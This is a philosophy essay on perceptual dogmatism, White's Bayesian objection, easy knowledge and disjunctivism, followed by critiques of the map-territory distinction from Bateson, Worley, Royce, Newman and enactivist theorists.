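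A dogmatist might also say that Ann's experience represents only the shape and colour of what is behind the curtain. A plastic replica has that shape and colour, so her experience would be accurate either way, and she would need a background belief to conclude that what she sees is a hand. *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* argues that distinguishing basic from non-basic visual contents in this way limits the force of White's examples. The distinction helps with a plastic replica, but less with a hologram, which isn't a solid object of any shape, or with a brain in a vat.

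### Changing the rules of probability

According to Miller, Brian Weatherson accepted in 2007 that dogmatism conflicts with orthodox Bayesianism and concluded that Bayesianism should change. *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* (Jehle and Weatherson 2012) proposes a specific change. White's calculation assumes that a hand either will appear or won't, so the two credences add up to 1. Intuitionistic logic, which developed out of the dispute about the foundations of mathematics that Korzybski discussed, doesn't accept "either it is so or it isn't" as a general law.

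In one of Jehle and Weatherson's models, a person can have a credence of 0.2 that a hand will appear and 0 that it won't. Their credence that there will be no misleading appearance can then start at 0.2 and rise to 1 when the hand appears. A slight doubt about whether classical logic is correct can be enough for something like this to happen, even if the person doesn't accept intuitionistic logic.

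This result shows that White's argument depends on classical logic, but it is a weak defence of dogmatism. Whether a hand appears when a curtain opens is a very clear yes-or-no question. Ann might be unsure which logic is right for infinite sets and still have no reason to let these two credences add up to less than 1. Also, the result shows only that some coherent set of credences behaves as dogmatists want, not that a reasonable person at the fair would have those credences.

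Kung replies in *On having no reason* that credences don't show everything about a person's reasons. A player who doesn't know how a card game works may divide credence equally among the possible results. Later the player learns the rules, which make those results equally likely. The credences haven't changed, but the player now has a reason for them.

So Ann might gain a reason to believe there are no fakes even though her credence that there are none falls. But the card player's new credences have better support because the player learned how the game works. Ann has learned only that something looks like a hand, which would be equally true of a fake.

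### Needing a reason without relying on it

White has another argument, about a "super-fake" hand whose magical powers prevent anyone from finding evidence that it is fake. Moore is about to raise his arms, and Ann supposedly has no justification yet for denying that he has a super-fake hand. Three things could happen:

- No hand appears, so Ann can deny that he has one.
- A hand appears and Ann finds a reason to suspect it. She can deny that it is a super-fake, because a super-fake would have left no such evidence.
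- A hand appears and Ann finds nothing suspicious. According to dogmatism, she can believe that it is a real hand, and so infer that it isn't a super-fake.

Ann can therefore foresee that, whatever happens, she will have justification for denying that there is a super-fake. White holds that if she has justification for believing this, she must already have justification for the denial, which contradicts the starting assumption.

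Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, avoids the contradiction by dropping that assumption. He thinks people have independent justification for rejecting sceptical possibilities, and would have it whatever they saw. But he denies that this is what makes Ann's experience justify her belief in the hand. Something can be necessary for a justification without being part of it. For example, Ann can't have justification for believing that a hand is there unless she can think about hands, but this ability isn't one of her reasons for believing it.

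Silins can accept every number in the table. Ann was right to start with a credence of 0.98 that there would be no fake and to lower it to 0.90. Her experience by itself supports her belief that the hand is there, but it gives her no new reason to believe that there is no fake. He therefore keeps Pryor's account of how experience justifies beliefs but gives up Moore's way of answering the sceptic.

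This fits the arithmetic better than the other replies, but Silins has to say where Ann's independent justification comes from. At the fair, it could come from what she knows about fairs. But no experience could justify rejecting the possibility that she is a brain in a vat, since the machine could have produced that experience too. Silins mentions several proposals without choosing one. One is that it is simply rational to reject such possibilities, and another is that a world of ordinary objects best explains our experiences. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright (2007) describes a rational warrant, not based on evidence, for accepting what perception presupposes.

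Miller finds it implausible that Ann needs prior justification for rejecting these possibilities. White's use of "justification" makes the requirement less demanding than it sounds, because a person can have justification for something they have never considered. A child, for example, doesn't have to think about brains in vats before believing that a hand is there.

Wright and Silins agree that Ann has some independent justification, and disagree only about whether her belief in the hand rests on it. Probability can't settle this, because both views are compatible with the same credences before and after she looks.

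### Learning about the hand itself

Miller's own reply relies on his view that seeing an object can directly raise a person's credence that it is there. In White's argument, Ann updates only on the claim that a hand appears. If her experience also raises her credence in a real hand to 0.99, leaving 0.01 for a fake, her credence that there is no fake rises from 0.98 to 0.99. This exceeds White's limit without breaking any law of probability. She can then adjust her other beliefs by Jeffrey conditionalisation.

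Miller is right that the Bayesian rules don't determine what a person learns from an experience. But if someone had asked Ann beforehand how likely a hand was to be real if one appeared, she should have said 0.90 by her own figures. If she could foresee that seeing it would make 0.99 reasonable, she should have said 0.99. That answer requires a starting credence of at least 0.99 that there would be no fake, so White's limit still applies, at a higher figure.

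Miller could answer that seeing a hand gives Ann more than she gets by supposing that she will see one. Moretti similarly argues that White treats an experience and a belief about having that experience as equally strong evidence, which dogmatists needn't accept. For example, Ann might remember the next day that a hand appeared to her, and the memory might support her belief that there was a hand less strongly than the experience did.

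The distinction makes dogmatism consistent with Bayesian rules, but the worry behind White's argument remains. A perfect replica would give Ann the whole experience, not just a belief that she was having it. Any extra force the experience has would be present with a fake too, so it is hard to see how that force could make a fake less likely. Moretti himself doubts that dogmatism does much against scepticism if Bayesians may also set their starting credences by virtues other than agreement with evidence.

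### A table under red light

Stewart Cohen raised the *problem of easy knowledge* in 2002. A table looks red to Ann, so she believes that it is red. From this she concludes that it isn't a white table with red light shining on it. She seems to have ruled out misleading lighting without checking the light.

McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, quotes a version in which Cohen imagines giving this kind of argument to his son. The boy doesn't doubt that the table is red, but wants to know how his father can tell that it isn't white under a red light. "It looks red, so it is red" still seems a poor answer. White has a more extreme example, in which someone tests their own colour vision with a set of cards. They note that one looks red and is red, that another looks blue and is blue, and so on. They conclude that their colour vision is perfect, though a colour-blind person testing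 themselves this way would get the same score.

Cohen considers the principle that a source gives a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. This principle would block the reasoning about the table, but it would make it hard to know anything by sight. Ann would have to find out that her eyes were reliable before learning anything from them, and she could hardly do that without using her senses. The problem therefore also affects other theories on which the senses can give knowledge before anyone has checked them. According to *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025), using a method to certify itself seems deeply wrong, but if the method is legitimate, it is unclear why it can't be used this way.

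Martin Davies, whom McBride discusses, distinguishes deciding what to believe from settling a question. If Ann already believes that the table is red, she should also believe what follows from this, including that it isn't white under red light. But if she treats the lighting as an open question, she can't settle it by relying on the table looking red. McBride thinks this is incomplete, because similar reasoning about a brain in a vat seems less objectionable. He suggests that the red light case seems worse because Ann could get better evidence by checking the lamp.

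That may explain people's reactions, but a weak argument is still weak when no better evidence is available. McBride's alternative is scepticism about the conclusion. Another option, from Silins, is that Ann has justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis independently of looking at the table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives a clearer case of the same kind. Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins. Someone sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she isn't Jocelyn. The girl's looks can support the first conclusion only if there is already some reason to think she isn't Jocelyn, such as news that Jocelyn is abroad. The inference is valid, but it adds no support beyond that reason. If the girl's passport identifies her as Jessica, the same inference does add support.

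The same is true of the table if Ann rules out red light because she knows the shop uses ordinary lamps. She can then know both that the table is red and that it isn't white under red light, but she doesn't know the second from how the table looks. This fits White's calculation. A white table under red light would look red, so the table's looking red makes that possibility more likely, if anything.

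### If the hand is part of the experience

Some direct realists think they can avoid these difficulties by treating the hand as part of Ann's experience. On this view, the experience is a relation between Ann and the hand. The best-known version, *disjunctivism*, holds that perceiving something and hallucinating it are different kinds of experience, even if the person can't tell them apart.

Suppose this means that when Ann sees a real hand, her evidence is "I see a hand" rather than "a hand appears". That evidence rules out a fake, so only the first row of the table remains, and her credence that there is no fake rises from 0.98 to 1. White's limit doesn't apply, because a fake would not have given her the same evidence.

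But Ann can't tell from the look of the hand which evidence she has. If it were a perfect replica, she would be just as ready to think "I see a hand", and would become certain of something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey points out that two different mental states can support the same belief. Both might support only the belief that she is either seeing a hand or under an illusion. A direct realist can also consistently require her to find out which kind of experience she is having before she relies on it.

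Silins objects that treating seeing as evidence gives people too much justification when they see accurately and too little when something deceives them. If Ann looks at a hand and her double looks just as carefully at a perfect replica, it seems unfair to call only Ann reasonable. The direct realist could answer that both are reasonable but only Ann knows there is a hand. This is plausible, but it separates knowledge from justification, and the sceptical argument was about justification.

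Brogaard and Gatzia argue in *Dogmatism, Seemings, and Non-Deductive Inferential Justification* that relational theorists need a form of dogmatism anyway. If relational theorists say Ann's experience justifies her belief only when combined with background beliefs, philosophers who think that experiences represent the world could say the same, and the relational theory would lose its claimed advantage. Brogaard and Gatzia add that the relational theory can't be extended to explain inferences that go beyond the evidence, such as reasonably expecting the next black sweet from an urn to be liquorice after tasting 1,000 that were. This second objection seems less serious, because a theory of how people know what they see doesn't also have to explain what justifies their predictions.

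### What looking can rule out

Suppose Ann also touches the hand behind the curtain, and that a real hand would feel warm and soft with a probability of 0.95, but a plastic one with a probability of only 0.01. If it feels warm and soft, her credence in a plastic fake falls from 0.10 to 0.001 ÷ (0.855 + 0.001), or about 0.001, far below the 0.02 she started with. Perception can therefore rule out a kind of error when that error would probably show up in some further test. Touching it wouldn't help against White's super-fake or a machine that feeds a brain every sensation, because both would also produce the feeling of a warm hand.

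This limit follows from conditionalisation, as long as Ann's evidence is how things look and feel. No amount of such evidence can lower her credence in a deception that was certain to produce it. She also cannot confirm that her colour vision is accurate merely by comparing it with itself. Dogmatists can accept both limits, as Silins does, and Pryor never claimed that perception was infallible.

The conclusion that Ann has no justification for believing in the hand depends on two further claims. The first is that she must have a good reason to trust appearances before they can justify anything, and the second is that no such reason exists. Pryor rejects the first claim, and so does Burge in *Entitlement*. Burge holds that perceptual beliefs can have a warrant that doesn't consist of reasons, and that knowledge doesn't require refuting sceptics. Silins and Wright reject the second claim. Sceptics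 often support the first by claiming that we perceive only appearances, a view that Reid denied and that most philosophers no longer accept in its old form.

On any of these non-sceptical views, Ann can know that the hand is there if it is real and nothing is wrong with her eyes or the light. But she can't use the sight of it to show a sceptic that those conditions hold.

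## Objections to the idea of a map and a territory

The coin, the sugar and the paint chip each raised the question of what belongs to the object and what belongs to the observer. This question assumes that a world exists apart from people's beliefs about it, and that those beliefs can match it or fail to. Critics have attacked both assumptions. Some of their arguments would undermine the warning against projection, that a feature people find in a thing may come from the people themselves. Others challenge only a theory of truth or of how people see.

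### Maps of maps

In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, a lecture in Korzybski's memory, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1970) argued that differences are what get from the territory onto a map. A map of a completely uniform plain would be blank inside its border, because a surveyor has something to draw only where the height changes or a wood meets a field. A paper map represents what was on the surveyor's retina, which is itself a representation. Bateson concluded that "the territory never gets in at all", because he thought anyone who kept tracing the process back would find an endless series of maps.

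If this were right, nobody could check whether a feature of the map was also a feature of the territory, and the warning against projection would be useless.

But the series ends. It runs from the paper to the surveyor's nerves, to the retina, and to light that bounced off a hill, and the hill is not a map of anything. Bateson's own footnote describes the process better. He writes there that at each step, whatever comes before is a territory and whatever comes after is a map of it. The hill never enters the surveyor's head, but it doesn't need to. Tyrone Cashman (2008), in *What Connects the Map to the Territory?*, remarks that he has a map of his coffee cup in his brain and would die if the cup itself were there.

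Cashman also finds a contradiction in the lecture. Bateson says that differences pass from the territory to the map. He also says that a difference is abstract, since the difference between a sheet of paper and a wooden lectern is not in the paper, the wood or the space between them. But everything in the territory has a place and a time, so the territory would contain no differences to pass on. Cashman proposes that the senses respond to changes, which do happen somewhere. Bateson had demonstrated this himself with a small mound of chalk on a blackboard. He said he couldn't feel the mound by pressing a finger straight down, but could feel it clearly by sliding the finger across.

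A more general objection is that nobody can compare a belief directly with reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* suggests that this may have done more than any other objection to turn people against the *correspondence theory*, on which a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. The argument is that if truth is correspondence, people must find out whether their beliefs correspond to reality before they can know anything. They can't step outside their minds to do this, so they would know nothing.

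The weak point is the claim about what knowledge requires. On the usual definitions, Ann knows that it is snowing if it is snowing and she justifiably believes that it is. She doesn't also have to know that her belief is true. Even if she does know that, she needn't know what truth consists in. People knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water was H₂O. Rival theories of truth face the same difficulty. If a true belief were one that fitted all of a person's other beliefs, checking it would mean going through every one of them.

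Cashman's own answer to Bateson is that people act on the world as well as observing it. "I can never feel the pencil directly, but I can break it directly", he writes. Someone can guess what is inside a pencil, snap it, and see whether the guess was right. A sceptic will say that the sight of the broken pencil is one more appearance, and Cashman has no answer to that. But he can explain why a traveller in Paris whose map puts Dresden to the west will not find Dresden by going west, even if every other map in the shop agrees. The regress leaves this out, and the traveller's failure would be hard to explain if there were only maps.

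### Truth as successful prediction

In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Gordon Seidoh Worley argues that the metaphor brings in assumptions that nobody needs:

1. The metaphor counts a belief as true if it accurately represents the territory, so it implies a correspondence theory of truth.
2. Such a theory must assume that a territory exists before it offers any way to test that assumption.
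3. Each unnecessary assumption is another way to be mistaken.
4. People have to rely on experience in any case, because even their reasons for doubting it come from experience.
5. We can call a belief true to the extent that it predicts experience, without assuming anything about what lies behind the experience.
6. Therefore, we should understand truth as successful prediction.

Worley would keep the metaphor for warning people not to confuse their thoughts with reality. The metaphor can also fit the new theory, with predictions as the map and experience as the territory. A driver who expects a hotel and arrives at the sea still has a bad map. The argument so far therefore concerns only the theory of truth.

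The first premise is doubtful. Deflationist philosophers think that "snow is white" is true if snow is white, and that there is nothing more to say about its truth. They reject the correspondence theory, but most still believe in a world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. One of Worley's readers objected to the second premise, pointing out that an assumption does little harm as long as people are willing to revise it.

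Another reader tested the argument with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The game runs on a grid of squares, each either on or off. What a square does next depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- A square that is on turns off if fewer than two neighbours are on.
- It stays on if two or three are on.
- It turns off if more than three are on.
- A square that is off turns on if exactly three neighbours are on.

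Suppose three squares in a row are on and the rest of the grid is off. The middle square has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end square has only one, so it turns off. The squares directly above and below the middle each have three, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again. Much larger patterns can work as computers, so a big enough grid could contain inhabitants that reason, or at least behave as if they did.

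In one thought experiment, A and B live on a grid of N × N squares. A says that a complete description of their world exists, a list that gives the state of all N² squares at each moment. B asks A to recite it. A can't, but is 99.99 per cent confident that the entries always follow four rules, and offers to show B experiments that support this. B replies that if A can't give every entry, there is no list and A is talking nonsense.

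A is right, since every square on the grid is either on or off. But A can't recite the list, because A is made of squares, and a record with one square for each entry would fill the whole grid and leave no room for A. A could save space by writing "everything to the north is off", but a disordered grid allows few such shortcuts.

Worley answered that the example works only because we see the grid from outside. Its inhabitants are like chess pieces that can see the board only from their own squares. When the reader asked whether A had then been right merely by luck, Worley said yes. The reader replied that A could treat the grid as a hypothesis. Each time its predictions came true, A's credence in it would rise, as conditionalisation requires, so A would not be relying on luck. Worley accepted that A could become almost certain this way, and objected only to assuming the grid from the start.

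This leaves little for Worley and the reader to disagree about. People who distinguish map from territory can treat the territory's existence as a well-supported conclusion, and so as part of their map. The dialogue is also limited, because it shows only that a world could contain facts none of its inhabitants could list, not that ours does.

The predictive theory also gives odd results for some beliefs. Suppose the coin under the hand falls into a furnace before anyone sees it, and leaves no trace of how it landed. "It landed heads" and "it landed tails" now predict exactly the same experiences, so on Worley's account neither can be truer than the other, even though the coin did land one way. Worley could say that the true belief is the one that fits what people would have seen if they had looked, but what they would have seen depends on how the coin was lying.

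A false belief can also predict well. One reader described someone who mostly meets people selected for being either clever or good at judging rare events. Among these people the two abilities may seem to exclude each other, even if they go together in the wider population. The belief that clever people judge rare events badly would keep predicting this person's experience. Worley accepted that truth then becomes subjective. Defenders of correspondence have long objected that rival theories allow a claim to be true for one person while its denial is true for another.

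Worley asks how "snow is white" could differ from "snow looks white to me" if we reason only from experience. If they didn't differ, nobody could mistake how a thing looks for how it is, and the warning against projection would have no purpose. But the two claims lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks the dress in the photograph *is* white and gold should expect it to look that way in the shop, and will be surprised when it doesn't, while someone who says only that it *looks* white and gold on a screen has made no prediction about the shop. A predictive theory therefore needs the distinction too.

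### The map of England in England

Worley also objects that the metaphor separates the mind from the world. Beliefs are states of brains, and brains are part of the territory. This is true, but it doesn't remove the distinction. A photograph of a room can hang in that room and still show the door in the wrong place.

A map inside its own territory raises a puzzle, which the philosopher Josiah Royce described in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899). He imagined levelling a patch of ground in England and drawing on it a perfect map of the country that showed every marking on the country's surface. The map is itself one of those markings, so it must include a picture of itself, which must include a smaller picture, and so on without end. If any map in the series had no map inside it, the original map would not be perfect.

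If England is 600 kilometres long and the scale is one to a thousand, the map is 600 metres long, the map within it is 60 centimetres long, and the next is just over half a millimetre long. The fifth would be only a few atoms long. Royce knew that nobody could make such a map, but he wanted to show how a single plan can require infinitely many parts. He connected this idea with Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one that can be matched, member for member, with only a part of itself. The whole numbers, for example, can be paired with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on.

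Dedekind's own example of an infinite set came from his mind. For any thought, there is the further thought that he can think about it, and another about that one. A mind that contained a perfect model of the world, including itself, would need to complete a similar infinite series, which no brain could hold.

Ordinary minds avoid the problem as ordinary maps do. Royce noted that an inexact, summary map, "such as we actually always make", need not show itself at all. A street map at a bus stop may have a dot marked "You are here", which stands for the map and its reader without copying either. Ann's belief that she has a credence of 0.7 in snow's being white likewise describes one credence without reproducing everything in her head, and she can stop there. Edney argues in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* that Korzybski overlooked this. Korzybski wanted maps to resemble language, which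 people can use to talk about language, so he adopted Royce's impossible map even though his main point was that useful maps are correct only in structure.

A mind therefore can't have a complete and exact model of a world that contains it. Any model people have must leave something out, which is a good reason to distinguish the map from the territory. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded*, a professor describes a map meant to leave nothing out, on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight, so people used the country as its own map instead.

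*The map is the territory*, an essay on the history of media, raises a different objection, that mapmakers working for states helped to create territories as political realities. A border may exist only because officials drew a line and others enforced it, and it would disappear if everyone stopped recognising it. Such things don't fit the definition of the territory as the world *whatever anyone thinks of it*. But one person can still be wrong about a border, for example by believing that she can cross it without a visa when she can't. A person's belief can also affect what it is about. If Ann becomes sure that she will miss her train, she may stop running and miss it. Even then, her belief is distinct from her missing the train, since a delay might have let her catch it.

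### When shared structure says too little

Korzybski's claim that a correct map shares the structure of its territory faces a more technical objection. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had made a similar claim about physics in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Votsis, in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, quotes him as saying that physical relations "merely correspond with" the ones we see, in a way that preserves their logical properties. On this view, we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our experience.

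The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because any collection of things can be given any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, on Korzybski's incorrect map, the dots for three cities run from left to right in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw. Logicians can treat a relation as a set of ordered pairs, so "is to the left of" on this map is the three pairs in the first column of the table. We can define a relation R among the real cities by listing the same three pairs.

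| Left of, on the incorrect map | R, among the cities | West of, among the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Paris | Yes | No |
| Dresden, Warsaw | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, Warsaw | Yes | Yes |

R is an artificial relation, but it is as good a set of pairs as any other, and it matches the incorrect map perfectly. The cities therefore have the structure of the incorrect map, and of every other order in which someone could draw them. Three cities form nine ordered pairs, counting each city paired with itself. A relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations among the cities. Someone who learns only that *some* relation among the cities has the map's structure learns nothing except how many cities there are, because the same is true of any three objects.

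The obvious reply is to specify which relation the map is supposed to show. If it is "west of", the incorrect map gets one pair out of three wrong. Korzybski specified this relation, so the objection does not refute his example, but it does refute his claim that structure is the only content of knowledge. Someone who knows that the relation is "west of" and not R knows more than its structure.

Relations among things that nobody can see are harder to specify. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell already had an answer, because he thought that we perceive some relations, which ties the structure to something definite. Scholars disagree about what he conceded. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published text of Russell's April 1928 letter to Newman is missing a crucial "not".

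Others have tried to exclude relations like R, for example by counting only causal relations. A surveyor draws one hill higher than another because the hills affected the instruments differently, whereas R had no effect on anyone's map. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to claims about structure. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only by restricting which relations count, a solution Melia and Saatsi had rejected. Both approaches require knowing something about causes or laws as well as about structure. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell more boldly, arguing that Newman never showed that claims about structure are uninformative. His argument is hard to accept for the three cities unless someone specifies the relation that orders them.

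Newman's objection makes the warning against projection stricter. To show that a feature of experience reflects something in the object, one has to name the relation that the two share, since a numerologist can claim a shared structure for any list of numbers. For example, a stronger sugar solution usually tastes sweeter, which matches the order of sweetness with the amount of dissolved sugar, and a chemist can measure that amount.

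### Seeing without a picture

Some psychologists and philosophers think the metaphor fits beliefs and road maps but not perception. James J. Gibson held that animals see by picking up information from the light around them as they move, without building an inner picture. Enactive theorists similarly describe perception as something a creature does by exploring its surroundings. *The Territory Is The Map*, an essay for general readers, explains one such theory, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan's sensorimotor theory, which holds that seeing is knowing how one's sensations would change if one moved.

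In an experiment the essay suggests, you stare straight ahead, take a coloured pencil from a box without looking, and slowly move it into view from the side. You probably won't be able to tell its colour until it is well into view, although the whole room seems to be in colour. On the picture theory, the brain must be colouring in the edges. On O'Regan's theory, it doesn't need to, because the room seems coloured all over if its colours are available wherever you look. Touch works in much the same way. Someone who grasps an object in the dark feels nothing in the gaps between their fingers, but doesn't take the object to have gaps in it.

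This is a good argument against a finished picture in the head, but a weaker one against representation. According to the essay, the brain predicts how each movement will change its signals, then corrects its errors. Predictions that can be wrong about what a movement will reveal are already quite like a map. The essay also points out that people spread across the planet without maps, guided by stars, tracks and the landmarks in songs. But a song that lists waterholes in order is a map in Korzybski's sense, and one that reversed two of them could kill a traveller. Beliefs about things out of sight are even harder to explain without representation. The lost driver has no sensory contact with the hotel, yet has a false belief about where it is.

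Even if O'Regan is right about seeing, the warning against projection still holds. One of the essay's readers replied that whatever people use to find their way around, whether a model or a set of skills, is a means of reaching the world and not the world itself. Another reader described making this kind of error while playing in goal, after dislocating a finger stopping a shot and not noticing. When the goalkeeper picked up the ball, it seemed to have a dent, because one finger wasn't touching the surface where it should have been.
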